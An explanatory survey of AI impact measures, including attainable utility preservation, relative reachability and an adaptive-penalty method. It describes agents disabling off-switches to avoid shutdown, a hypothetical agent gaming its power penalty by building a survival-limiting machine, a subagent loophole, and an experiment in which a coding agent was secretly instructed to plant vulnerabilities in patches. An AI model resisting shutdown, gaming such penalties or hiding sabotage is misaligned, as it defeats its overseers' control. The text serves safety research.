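# Impact measures for AI: limiting the agent's own power or protecting other people's options

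## What an impact measure is and whose abilities it can track

An impact measure is a term in an AI agent's objective that penalises changes to the world, or to someone's abilities, beyond what the task needs. AI safety researchers developed such measures because a designer can usually describe a task fairly well but cannot list everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. A general penalty on disturbance is meant to cover what the designer left out.

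The usual example of the problem comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and the designer may not be able to foresee every such accident. An objective that covers one feature of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the environment may already reflect what people prefer.

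Current AI agents still make changes that users have not authorised, even when they complete the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks that required software tools. The models made such changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the requested goal. The risk was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on clearly worded tasks with structural traps. These figures show that the problem persists, but not that impact measures would solve it, because most of those measures come from work on much simpler agents in small simulated worlds.

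Amodei and colleagues wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Their real concern was negative externalities, the harms that an agent's actions impose on others, and they described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding those harms. Much of the later work measures side effects, and how closely a measure tracks harm to other people depends on what it counts.

### States, rewards and attainable utility

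Impact measures use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1.

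The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. A Q-value is the same expected sum for an agent that first takes a given action in that state, whether or not the policy selects it, and follows the policy afterwards.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses "attainable utility" for the highest value that any policy can achieve from a given state under a given reward function. An optimal policy achieves this value in every state. Attainable utility is the value a party could expect to obtain from the present state if it pursued a given goal, whether or not it actually has that goal.

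Suppose that a reward function gives a robot a single reward of 1 when it reaches a window three steps away, and that γ is 0.9. The reward arrives on the third step, after two rounds of discounting, so the robot's attainable utility is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Stepping towards the window also has a Q-value of 0.81. Standing still for one step first has a Q-value of about 0.73, because the reward comes a step later. If a fallen shelf makes the shortest route five steps long, attainable utility drops to about 0.66, and if the shelf blocks every route, it drops to zero.

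These numbers are useful even if nobody assigns the robot the task of going to the window. An auxiliary reward is a reward function used only to test how someone's abilities have changed. For impact measures, a party's power is its average ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

### The penalty and the baseline

Most proposals fit a single formula, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write in nearly the same way:

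total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

An impact measure compares the actual situation with a baseline situation. The deviation measure turns the difference between the two into a number, and the weight λ sets how much task reward the agent should give up to reduce that number.

A weighted penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible effects, which would stop an agent from making an omelette because a broken egg is as irreversible as a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues explain that, with a suitable weight, the penalty exceeds the small reward for taking a short cut through the vase but not the large reward for making the omelette. Finding a suitable weight can be difficult. Turner suggests reading the weight, λ, loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. In practice, designers often start with a high weight and lower it until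 the agent does what they want. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, in which case a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage.

The obvious baseline, the agent's starting state, works badly when things other than the agent change the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, nothing can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, even though leaving it alone would take no longer. The impact measure creates an interference incentive, which is a motive for the agent to stop events it did not cause.

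The inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, removes this motive. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent incurs no penalty for it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that rescues it incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent can do better by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

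Turner's remedy is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, taking everything that has already happened as given. The agent is penalized for each effect once, when it acts, so it has no reason to reverse the rescue. Comparing only the immediate states would miss delayed effects. For example, a vase the agent has just placed on a belt is still intact a moment later, even though it will soon break. To catch such effects, the designer can run both situations forward in a model, with the agent idle in each, and compare what follows.

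Even so, the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for some offsetting that anyone would want. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that leaves the front door open on its way to the shops, so that the wind can knock over a vase indoors. The agent is penalised when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it would not reduce the penalty. Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If an agent is driving a car on a motorway, the inaction baseline is probably a crash, and a small deviation from a bad baseline is still a bad outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the side-effects literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of good performance.

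### What the penalty counts, and for whom

A deviation measure that counts raw physical change can give odd results. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer describes the state. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of its waste. The controller might choose a reaction that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Measures based on abilities avoid part of this problem, since the position of a fan blade hardly affects what anyone can do, but they require the designer to choose whose abilities to track.

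Designing an impact measure involves three separate choices: whose abilities to count, what baseline to compare them with, and whether to penalise losses, gains or both.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, meaning states that become harder for the agent to reach than they would be under the baseline. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises both gains and losses in the agent's own attainable utility for auxiliary rewards. To show why gains matter, Turner gives the case of an agent whose designers are about to switch it off. If the agent disables the switch, it keeps abilities it would have lost through inaction. This is a gain compared with inaction, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the choice between reachability and attainable utility is separate from the choice of whether to penalise gains, so a designer could penalise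 every change in reachability, or only losses in attainable utility.

When the abilities belong to people, a penalty on gains discourages the agent from making anyone more capable, even if that is the purpose of the task. A penalty on losses alone does not limit how much the agent can strengthen one person, as long as nobody else's measured abilities fall.

Four parties matter here. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange its own work. The assistant is the agent. The manager is the operator, the person or organisation whose task the agent carries out (the paper's term is "user"). The other team members are bystanders, people whom the agent affects but does not serve. If the assistant also started a second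 program to watch for cancelled bookings and claim the rooms, that program would be a subagent, a separate system that the agent creates or starts.

AUP and relative reachability are agent-anchored measures, meaning that the designer computes them from what the AI agent could do or reach. Heitzig and Potham (2026) write in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that these measures quantify what the agent's actions foreclose "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability". Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had already drawn this contrast in *Be Considerate*, and proposed adding to the agent's reward a term for the returns that others in the environment could expect. Their measure is person-anchored, meaning that it is computed from what one or more people could do or reach. Heitzig and Potham start from the range of goals that people could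 attain, while Yang and colleagues use empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much a party's actions determine its future states.

One reason to anchor a measure to the agent is convenience, since an agent can learn its own Q-values by trial and error without having to model the people around it. Turner also makes a substantive argument, using the example of a robot in a factory. Spilt paint interferes with many different objectives, and broken equipment with many more, so an agent that preserves its own ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. This holds only as far as the agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. Because the argument concerns different goals of one agent, extending it to other people requires the further assumption that what keeps the agent's options open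 also keeps theirs open.

Person-anchored measures don't need that assumption, but they need more information. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent has a probability distribution over value functions representing others' interests. Heitzig and Potham's approach doesn't require knowing anyone's actual goals, but it does require a model of how people would behave if they had each of many possible goals. Errors in the distribution or the behavior model carry over into the measure.

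### Being able to act and having power over someone

In ordinary speech, "power" covers more than the ability to achieve goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a long dispute between two ways of defining it. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin also saw power as a capacity to do something. The sociologist Max Weber instead defined it as the probability that one actor in a relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Some theorists treat power over others as one kind of capacity, the capacity to impose one's will, but Pitkin thought the two concepts were fundamentally different.

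Attainable utility fits Hobbes's and Pitkin's accounts of power because it describes what a party could bring about. It reflects domination only indirectly. Suppose the scheduling assistant gets the manager the right to cancel anybody's booking. The others can book rooms exactly as before if the manager never uses this right, but they may hardly be able to book at all if the manager uses it freely. Any estimate of what the team could achieve therefore depends on an assumption about how the manager will behave, and a designer who assumes the manager won't use the right will find that the team has lost nothing.

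Impact measures differ in whether they register even simpler transfers of power, in which an action leaves the agent no stronger but makes someone else much stronger or weaker. For example, the robot three steps from the window might leave a heavy trolley in the only doorway on the route. The robot can push the trolley without losing a step, so its attainable utility for reaching the window is still 0.81. A colleague who is equally far away but cannot move the trolley drops from 0.81 to zero. The robot might also give its operator a key to every room in the building when the robot has no use for the key.

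## Penalising change in the agent's own attainable utility

Leaving the trolley in the doorway would add nothing to an AUP penalty for the goal of reaching the window, because the robot's own attainable utility for that goal would not change.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed AUP for a process in which designers supply a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers revise it when they notice mistakes. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little lasting harm, because a revised reward will send it to the right one. But if the robot breaks expensive equipment, even a good revision may leave it unable to earn much reward. AUP is meant to keep the agent able to pursue the corrected goal and the designers able to make the correction.

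### The penalty, step by step

The designer first chooses a finite set of auxiliary rewards, which need not include the correct one. The agent learns Q-values for each of them alongside those for its task. To evaluate an action a in state s, it takes each auxiliary reward in turn and compares the Q-value of a with the Q-value of doing nothing for one step, written ∅. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences:

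penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Doubling a reward function doubles its Q-values without changing which policy is best, so the raw size of this sum means little. The designer therefore divides it by a scale. One choice is the agent's total ability after doing nothing, which works if the auxiliary rewards are positive:

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximises the task reward R minus the weighted, scaled penalty:

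R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Suppose a robot must put down a heavy box that it cannot lift again. Leaving the box in a doorway earns a task reward of 1, and leaving it against the wall, slightly off target, earns 0.8. Three auxiliary rewards each give 1 for reaching a different place: a window three steps away, a charger two steps away and a sink five steps away. The discount factor γ is 0.9. A box in the doorway would make the window unreachable and add two steps to the walk to the sink.

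| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of doing nothing | Q-value of blocking the doorway | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Charger | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Sink | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Total | 2.13 | | 0.84 |

The scaled penalty is 0.84 / 2.13, or about 0.39. With λ at 0.67, the default in the original experiments, the penalty subtracts 0.26 from the value of blocking the doorway, leaving 0.74. A box against the wall changes none of the three Q-values, so that option keeps its value of 0.8 and the robot chooses it. If λ were 0.4, blocking the doorway would be worth 0.84 and the robot would do that instead.

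The deduction is much smaller for actions that are easy to undo. If the robot could clear the box away in one step, blocking the doorway would delay its arrival at the window and the sink by only one step, and the deduction would fall from 0.26 to 0.04. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) proved a general version of this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Suppose an agent can reliably travel from one state to another and back, and the longer leg takes k steps. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the agent's attainable utilities in the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.97 and three steps each way, the limit is 2.9, while attainable utility can be as high as 33.3.

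The scale also determines the penalty for finishing the task. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent cannot pursue any auxiliary reward afterwards, so all the Q-values for that action are zero and the penalty equals the scale. A goal with a reward of 1 is then worth 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

### Why random goals can protect an unstated one

In the original experiments, Turner and colleagues generated each auxiliary reward by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. These rewards contain no information about what the designers want, but they can still help to protect the designers' goal if attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together, as Turner's factory argument assumes. Attainable utilities often do this in daily life. For example, going hiking makes it harder to reach the airport quickly and also takes time away from learning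 woodwork.

The assumption that attainable utilities are related is an empirical claim about environments, and the experiments gave it some support. If they were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to draw an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to resemble a rule against side effects, but five were enough.

Turner's essay on these results, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, connects the random rewards to power. With many random draws, the average penalty per reward approximates the average absolute change in the agent's attainable utility. This is always at least as large as the absolute change in average attainable utility, which is the change in the agent's power, so a large gain or loss of power always brings a large penalty. The penalty can also be large when power stays the same. If an action raises one attainable utility by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3,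 the average does not change, but the two changes add 0.6 to the sum.

### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, which are small boards of squares where an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Each one contained a particular temptation:

- **Crate:** the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- **Pacing human:** the direct route runs into a person walking back and forth, who vanishes on contact.
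- **Off-switch:** the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables a switch, and it cannot reach the goal in time otherwise.
- **Vase:** the agent earns its reward by pushing a vase off a conveyor belt, and may then put it back to reduce the penalty.
- **Pallet:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and an agent with a poor baseline may block it to keep the world as it was.

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 from its performance score, but the agent never observed this. By default it trained for 6,000 episodes with 30 random auxiliary rewards. The comparison agents were a Q-learner with no penalty, an agent using relative reachability, and versions of AUP that each changed one design choice. All except the Q-learner and the "one-step" version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of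 the world.

| Agent | Crate | Pacing human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| One-step AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
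| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

To pass the off-switch test, an agent had to leave the switch alone and be shut down before finishing its task. One-step AUP failed because of how it represents doing nothing. It compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then doing whatever best serves the auxiliary reward, which usually means disabling the switch a step later, so the two futures are nearly the same. In Turner and colleagues' example, the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1 / (1 − γ), which is 250 at the experiments' γ of 0.996. Planning solves the problem because the agent can compare disabling the switch and then waiting several steps with waiting throughout.

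Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, mostly because it used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well. The results are therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for measuring attainable utility instead of reachability.

The AUP agent also passes the test with the pacing human, but its calculation doesn't represent what the person could do. The "human" in this world is an object that disappears when touched. The agent steers around it because removing it would put every state that contains it beyond the agent's reach.

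### SafeLife and a single random goal

The gridworlds had dozens of states, and the off-switch world had only about 19. In a world with billions of states, an agent could not realistically learn Q-values for a reward that gives each state a random number. Turner and colleagues therefore needed another kind of random goal when they moved to SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, cells on a grid come alive, survive or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread far.

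The SafeLife agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green patterns were also present but did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differed from the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, then learned to reduce each observation to one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. A separate network spent a million steps learning Q-values for it. In the standard set-up, the agent then trained on the penalised task reward for 3.9 million steps while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty formula was simpler than before, as it averaged the absolute differences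 across auxiliary rewards and left out the scale.

Turner and colleagues mainly compared the AUP agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. The AUP agent used the same algorithm with the penalty added. They also tested DQN, another standard algorithm, and a "naive" agent penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state. They generally used four sets of eight random levels for each task and trained each agent five times on each set.

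The benefit varied widely between tasks. On an easy building task, AUP's side effects were 27.8% of PPO's, and it earned more reward. On a building task where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, its side effects were 39% of PPO's and its reward was 111% of PPO's. On a building task with more green cells, its side effects were 63% of PPO's, and it earned less reward. On the task of removing red cells, AUP matched PPO's reward, but its side effects were still about three quarters of PPO's.

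The naive agent did better than AUP on side effects in the red-cell task and in the building task with more green cells, but it earned less reward in both. Those levels barely change unless the agent acts, so penalising any departure from the starting state comes close to penalising side effects. AUP's advantage was clearest in the task where yellow cells kept appearing on their own, in which the naive agent usually earned no reward.

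Some of the results lack a good explanation. Adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight worked worse than one. Turner and colleagues suspected that attainable utilities are so strongly correlated that a single auxiliary reward captures most of the significant damage. That would explain why one is enough, but not why more work worse. They also suspected that the penalty was helping the agent learn its task, since AUP sometimes learned faster than PPO. If so, some of the improvement in reward came from better training.

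The agents in the main comparison were also tested on the levels they had trained on. In further tests, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though even at its worst settings, AUP had a lower side-effect score than PPO. AUP became more cautious when the weight λ rose to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving.

In a note from June 2021, Turner narrowed the claim in *Attainable Utility Preservation*. Turner still expected AUP to solve a significant part of the side-effects problem for a single, less-than-human-level AI serving one person. But the method works best when the agent physically handles the things around it, because damage to them changes its own Q-values. An effect on the other side of the world might not change them at all.

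### Using the agent's own reward

In 2020 Turner also proposed a substantially different penalty for agents far more capable than any in these tests. He was concerned that such an agent would find ways to gain power without changing how much auxiliary reward it could attain. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which the agent is switched on. This is normally a good proxy for power, because most ways of gaining power also help an agent stay on. But the agent could build a machine that detects when the agent is pursuing survival as an end in itself, and then limits the agent to its original chances of surviving. The agent's attainable utility for survival would stay level while its ability to pursue its real task grew.

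Turner's solution was to use the task reward R as the auxiliary reward. If catastrophes come through power-seeking, as Turner conjectures, then what matters is the agent's motive for gaining power, which is to do better at its own task. The agent cannot become much better able to earn R while keeping its measured ability to earn R constant. The agent is actually maximising R minus a penalty, but because the penalty can only reduce what it can attain, a limit on its attainable utility for R also limits what it can attain under the penalised reward.

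This change required three others. A Q-value includes the immediate reward, so comparing Q-values for R would penalise the agent just for earning reward. Turner excluded the immediate reward by comparing only the attainable utility expected from the next state onwards.

Dividing the penalty by the agent's existing ability makes it smaller as the agent becomes more powerful. A very capable agent might also be able to achieve almost everything from almost any position, so even important gains in power would look small. So Turner divided instead by what the agent would lose by waiting one step.

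Finally, Turner stopped penalising losses. An agent that works cautiously, or uses up a reward available only once, reduces its own attainable utility for R, and there was no reason to discourage that. The resulting penalty is:

λ × max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Here V is attainable utility for the task reward, s′ is the next state if the agent acts, s″ is the next state if it does nothing, and E is the expected value. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, the denominator is zero and the agent waits.

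Turner tested the new penalty in the off-switch gridworld. The one-step AUP agent had disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, while the revised agent did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. Turner acknowledged that the revision left a loophole involving subagents.

Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability paper, did not accept the revision as a good impact measure. She objected, among other things, that it puts the task and the penalty in direct conflict. She expected the agent either to do nothing or to maximise its reward much as before, depending on λ.

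The robot three steps from the window shows how this could happen. Let its task be to reach the window for a single reward of 1, with γ at 0.9. A first step towards the window raises its attainable utility from 0.81 to 0.9, a gain of 0.09. Waiting would lower it from 0.81 to 0.73, a loss of about 0.08. Dividing the gain by this loss and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of about 1.1λ for the step. The second step incurs the same penalty, and the last incurs none because it uses up the reward. Discounted to the start, the reward is worth 0.81 and the penalties total about 2.1λ. If λ is above roughly 0.38, the robot never moves. If λ is lower, it takes the shortest route, as it would with no penalty. This example has no safer route for the robot to choose, so it cannot show that the same thing would happen in a more complex world, but it shows that the formula can produce the all-or-nothing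 result that Krakovna predicted.

Her other main objection was that the revised penalty cannot prevent ordinary side effects, even in principle. A random auxiliary reward has some chance of reflecting things that people care about. The task reward is a poor guide to those things, and nobody would need an impact measure if it were a good one. Krakovna gave the example of an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escaped and caused a pandemic, the AI might be no better at designing viruses, so it would receive no penalty. But it would be penalised for reading a biology textbook, because that would make it better at its task.

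Turner agreed that the revised penalty would perform badly in SafeLife but said that it was meant for a different danger. Turner argued that a sufficiently intelligent system might avoid breaking vases to stay out of trouble, as long as people still had power over it, so the priority was to stop it from gaining power over them. Turner also said that random rewards suit SafeLife because people can affect a level only through the agent, so when the agent preserves its own options it also preserves theirs. That reasoning doesn't apply in an office or a factory, where people act for themselves and can lose abilities that the agent keeps.

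Krakovna was not convinced that power-seeking would be the main route to catastrophe. She pointed out that the revision had been tested only on the off-switch gridworld, and suggested another test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should produce the first outcome, rather than just switch between the other two as λ changes.

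Turner and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also disagreed about whether the underlying idea makes sense. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah replied that this sounds clear only because the instruction names the forbidden changes. It is much less obvious whether repairing a machine, finding better steel or making people work longer hours counts as becoming more able to produce paperclips. Turner accepted that critics had good arguments against these equations, but still thought somebody might find a better way to express the idea.

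Turner later added a warning to the proposal that it treats rewards as goals, which Turner had come to see as a serious misconception. During training, reward strengthens or weakens whatever inside the network produced the behavior, and it often works more like a learning rate for each training example than like a target. The AUP formula describes what an agent would do if it maximised the penalised reward. A network trained with that reward may learn to avoid the acts that reduced its reward in training without learning a general aversion to gaining power, so the argument about optimal agents does not establish how the network would act in new situations.

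### General scores and an adjustable weight

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP for an agent that cannot observe the full state of the world. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible states, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the expected value of each auxiliary function under that distribution, compared with inaction.

Nayebi's objective has five ranked terms, and this penalty is the fourth. Deferring to a human, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth rank above it, and the task reward ranks below it. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher term. Nayebi proves that an agent maximising this objective in a one-round shutdown game will wait for human approval and leave the switch working. The ranking removes the need to find a good λ, but it also prevents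 a valuable enough task from justifying some impact, which λ allows.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps that trade-off but adjusts λ while the agent is working. It also replaces the Q-values with scores from any source, such as a smaller language model or a simple safety check. Each scorer, called an overseer, rates the proposed action and a cautious baseline action. The penalty is the sum, across overseers, of the absolute difference between the two ratings, and the agent chooses the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty.

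After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The designer sets α, the acceptable average loss, and η, the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse that increase. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. They assume that the baseline action is always harmless, that every alternative to it receives some penalty, and that the system receives the true loss after each action. They also show that the guarantee weakens only gradually when feedback is noisy or late.

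The main experiment used 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security vulnerability into the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the baseline. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch in ten separate calls, given four random files from the project.

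Without the penalty, the system deployed a vulnerable patch for 55.0% of issues and solved 29.0%. With the penalty and a target of 5%, it deployed vulnerable patches for 5.0% and solved 14.3%. Always using the baseline patch would have solved 12.0% with no vulnerabilities, so at this setting the method gave up most of what the stronger patches could have added. The controller also received feedback after every choice on whether the patch was vulnerable, which an organisation using such a system would often not know.

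The method reduced reward less in text-based adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical actions. In one game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. In another, the same target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, while the agent kept 76% of the reward.

Overman and Bayati also compared the adjustable weight with ordinary AUP's fixed λ in a gridworld they built, where an agent crosses a field of animals that are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both agents used the same Q-values, one set for each of eight species. At nearly equal rates of harmful steps (22.5% for the fixed weight and 22.9% for the adjustable one), the adjustable agent earned more total reward, 70 against 62. In a sample winter run, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while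 the adjustable agent visited 36 squares but did more harm, 55 units against 19.

Replacing Q-values with general scores means the penalty can reflect other people's interests. One of the overseers in the adventure games rated respect for other people's autonomy, which ordinary AUP cannot represent. But such a rating is a language model's opinion of an action rather than a calculation of what anyone could still achieve. The formula also keeps AUP's absolute value, so a patch that the overseers score as safer than the baseline incurs the same penalty as one they score as less safe by the same amount. Because the guarantee covers only an average over many actions, Overman and Bayati recommend separate monitoring for rare catastrophes.

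## Protecting reachable states and future tasks

Relative reachability is older than AUP and uses a narrower set of goals. AUP can use any auxiliary reward, whereas relative reachability uses only the goals of reaching each state of the environment. The penalty depends on how much longer the agent would now need to reach each state than it would under the baseline.

### Counting the states the agent can reach

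Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as follows:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all the policies it could follow. The state the agent is in has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ at 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.9² = 0.81. (The exponent counts every step here, while the earlier window example left the first step undiscounted.)

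The penalty compares the current state s with the baseline state s′ and averages the losses over all |S| states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y))

If nothing in the environment is random, each term is max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n), where n′ is the number of steps to y from the baseline state and n is the number from the current state. Suppose an agent shuts a gate, and a storeroom that would have been two steps away is now five steps away. With γ = 0.9, the loss for that state is 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.22. If the agent had instead shortened the route from five steps to two, the difference would be −0.22 and the loss would be zero, so a shorter route to one place cannot make up for a longer route to another.

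If γ is 1, delay does not affect the penalty, so the gate would add nothing to it. Only states that the agent can never reach again would count.

Averaging over all states makes the penalty grow with the damage. Some earlier methods penalised an agent only for becoming unable to return to its starting state, which treats every irreversible act alike. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With γ at 1, an agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach two of the four states, so its penalty is 0.5. Breaking the second vase makes a third state unreachable and raises the penalty to 0.75. The earlier penalty would be 1 in both cases, so after breaking the first vase the agent would have no reason to spare the second.

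The exact calculation covers every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a representative sample of states, or giving partial credit for reaching a similar state. As with the spinning fan, the result also depends on how the designer describes a state. If the description included the position of every air molecule, the agent could never return to any state. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said she wanted the description to be as coarse as possible while still separating the states that people value differently.

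### Rewarding the agent for tasks it might get later

The 2018 formula was an intuitive proposal, and Krakovna later called it somewhat ad hoc. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tried to derive a measure from why side effects matter. They reasoned that someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room cannot later put flowers in that vase. On this view, the broken vase would not matter if nobody ever used the room again.

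They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for its ability to complete an unknown future task:

r_future(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

In each future task i, the agent must reach a particular goal state, and F(i) is the probability that this task comes next. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^n, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal from s, so it is the same as reachability. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because 1 − γ stands for the chance that the current task stops at any given step.

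Krakovna and colleagues made every state equally likely to be the next goal. They expected these simple goals to cover more complicated ones, since an agent that has preserved each of two vases can also do a task that needs both.

### Taking food from a person who is eating it

In this basic form, the reward gives the agent a reason to stop people from using things up. Suppose a person is eating a sandwich. Once the sandwich is gone, the agent cannot complete any future task that involves it, so the agent can earn more reward by taking the sandwich away.

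A world with two states shows the size of this motive. The sandwich is on the plate in one state, and the person has eaten it in the other. If the agent waits, the person eats the sandwich at the next step, but it stays uneaten as long as the agent keeps taking it away. Both states are equally likely as future goals, and γ is 0.9. Leaving aside the reward for the first moment, which is the same either way, waiting is worth 0.45β and taking the sandwich is worth 0.855β. Taking it is worth more because the agent can still let the person eat later, which keeps both goals within reach. With this discount factor, the motive disappears only if the goal of an eaten sandwich is at least ten times as likely as the goal of an uneaten one.

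This is the same interference incentive as in the sushi restaurant. Krakovna and colleagues define it formally by removing the task reward, since an agent with no task should leave the sandwich alone. An impact measure creates an interference incentive if an agent with no task could score better than it would by following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

Their solution adds an imaginary reference agent, which follows the baseline policy from the beginning while the real agent works on its task. For each possible future task, both agents then head for the goal, the real one from the current state and the reference agent from the baseline state. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent earns the reward only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world, the value of a goal becomes:

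γ^max(n, n′) = min(γ^n, γ^n′)

The reference agent has let the person eat, so it can never complete a task that needs the sandwich. The real agent gets nothing for such a task, even if it is holding the sandwich. In the two-state example, waiting is still worth 0.45β, but taking the sandwich is now worth only 0.405β, because it delays the only goal that can still earn a reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in any deterministic environment, no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline policy does.

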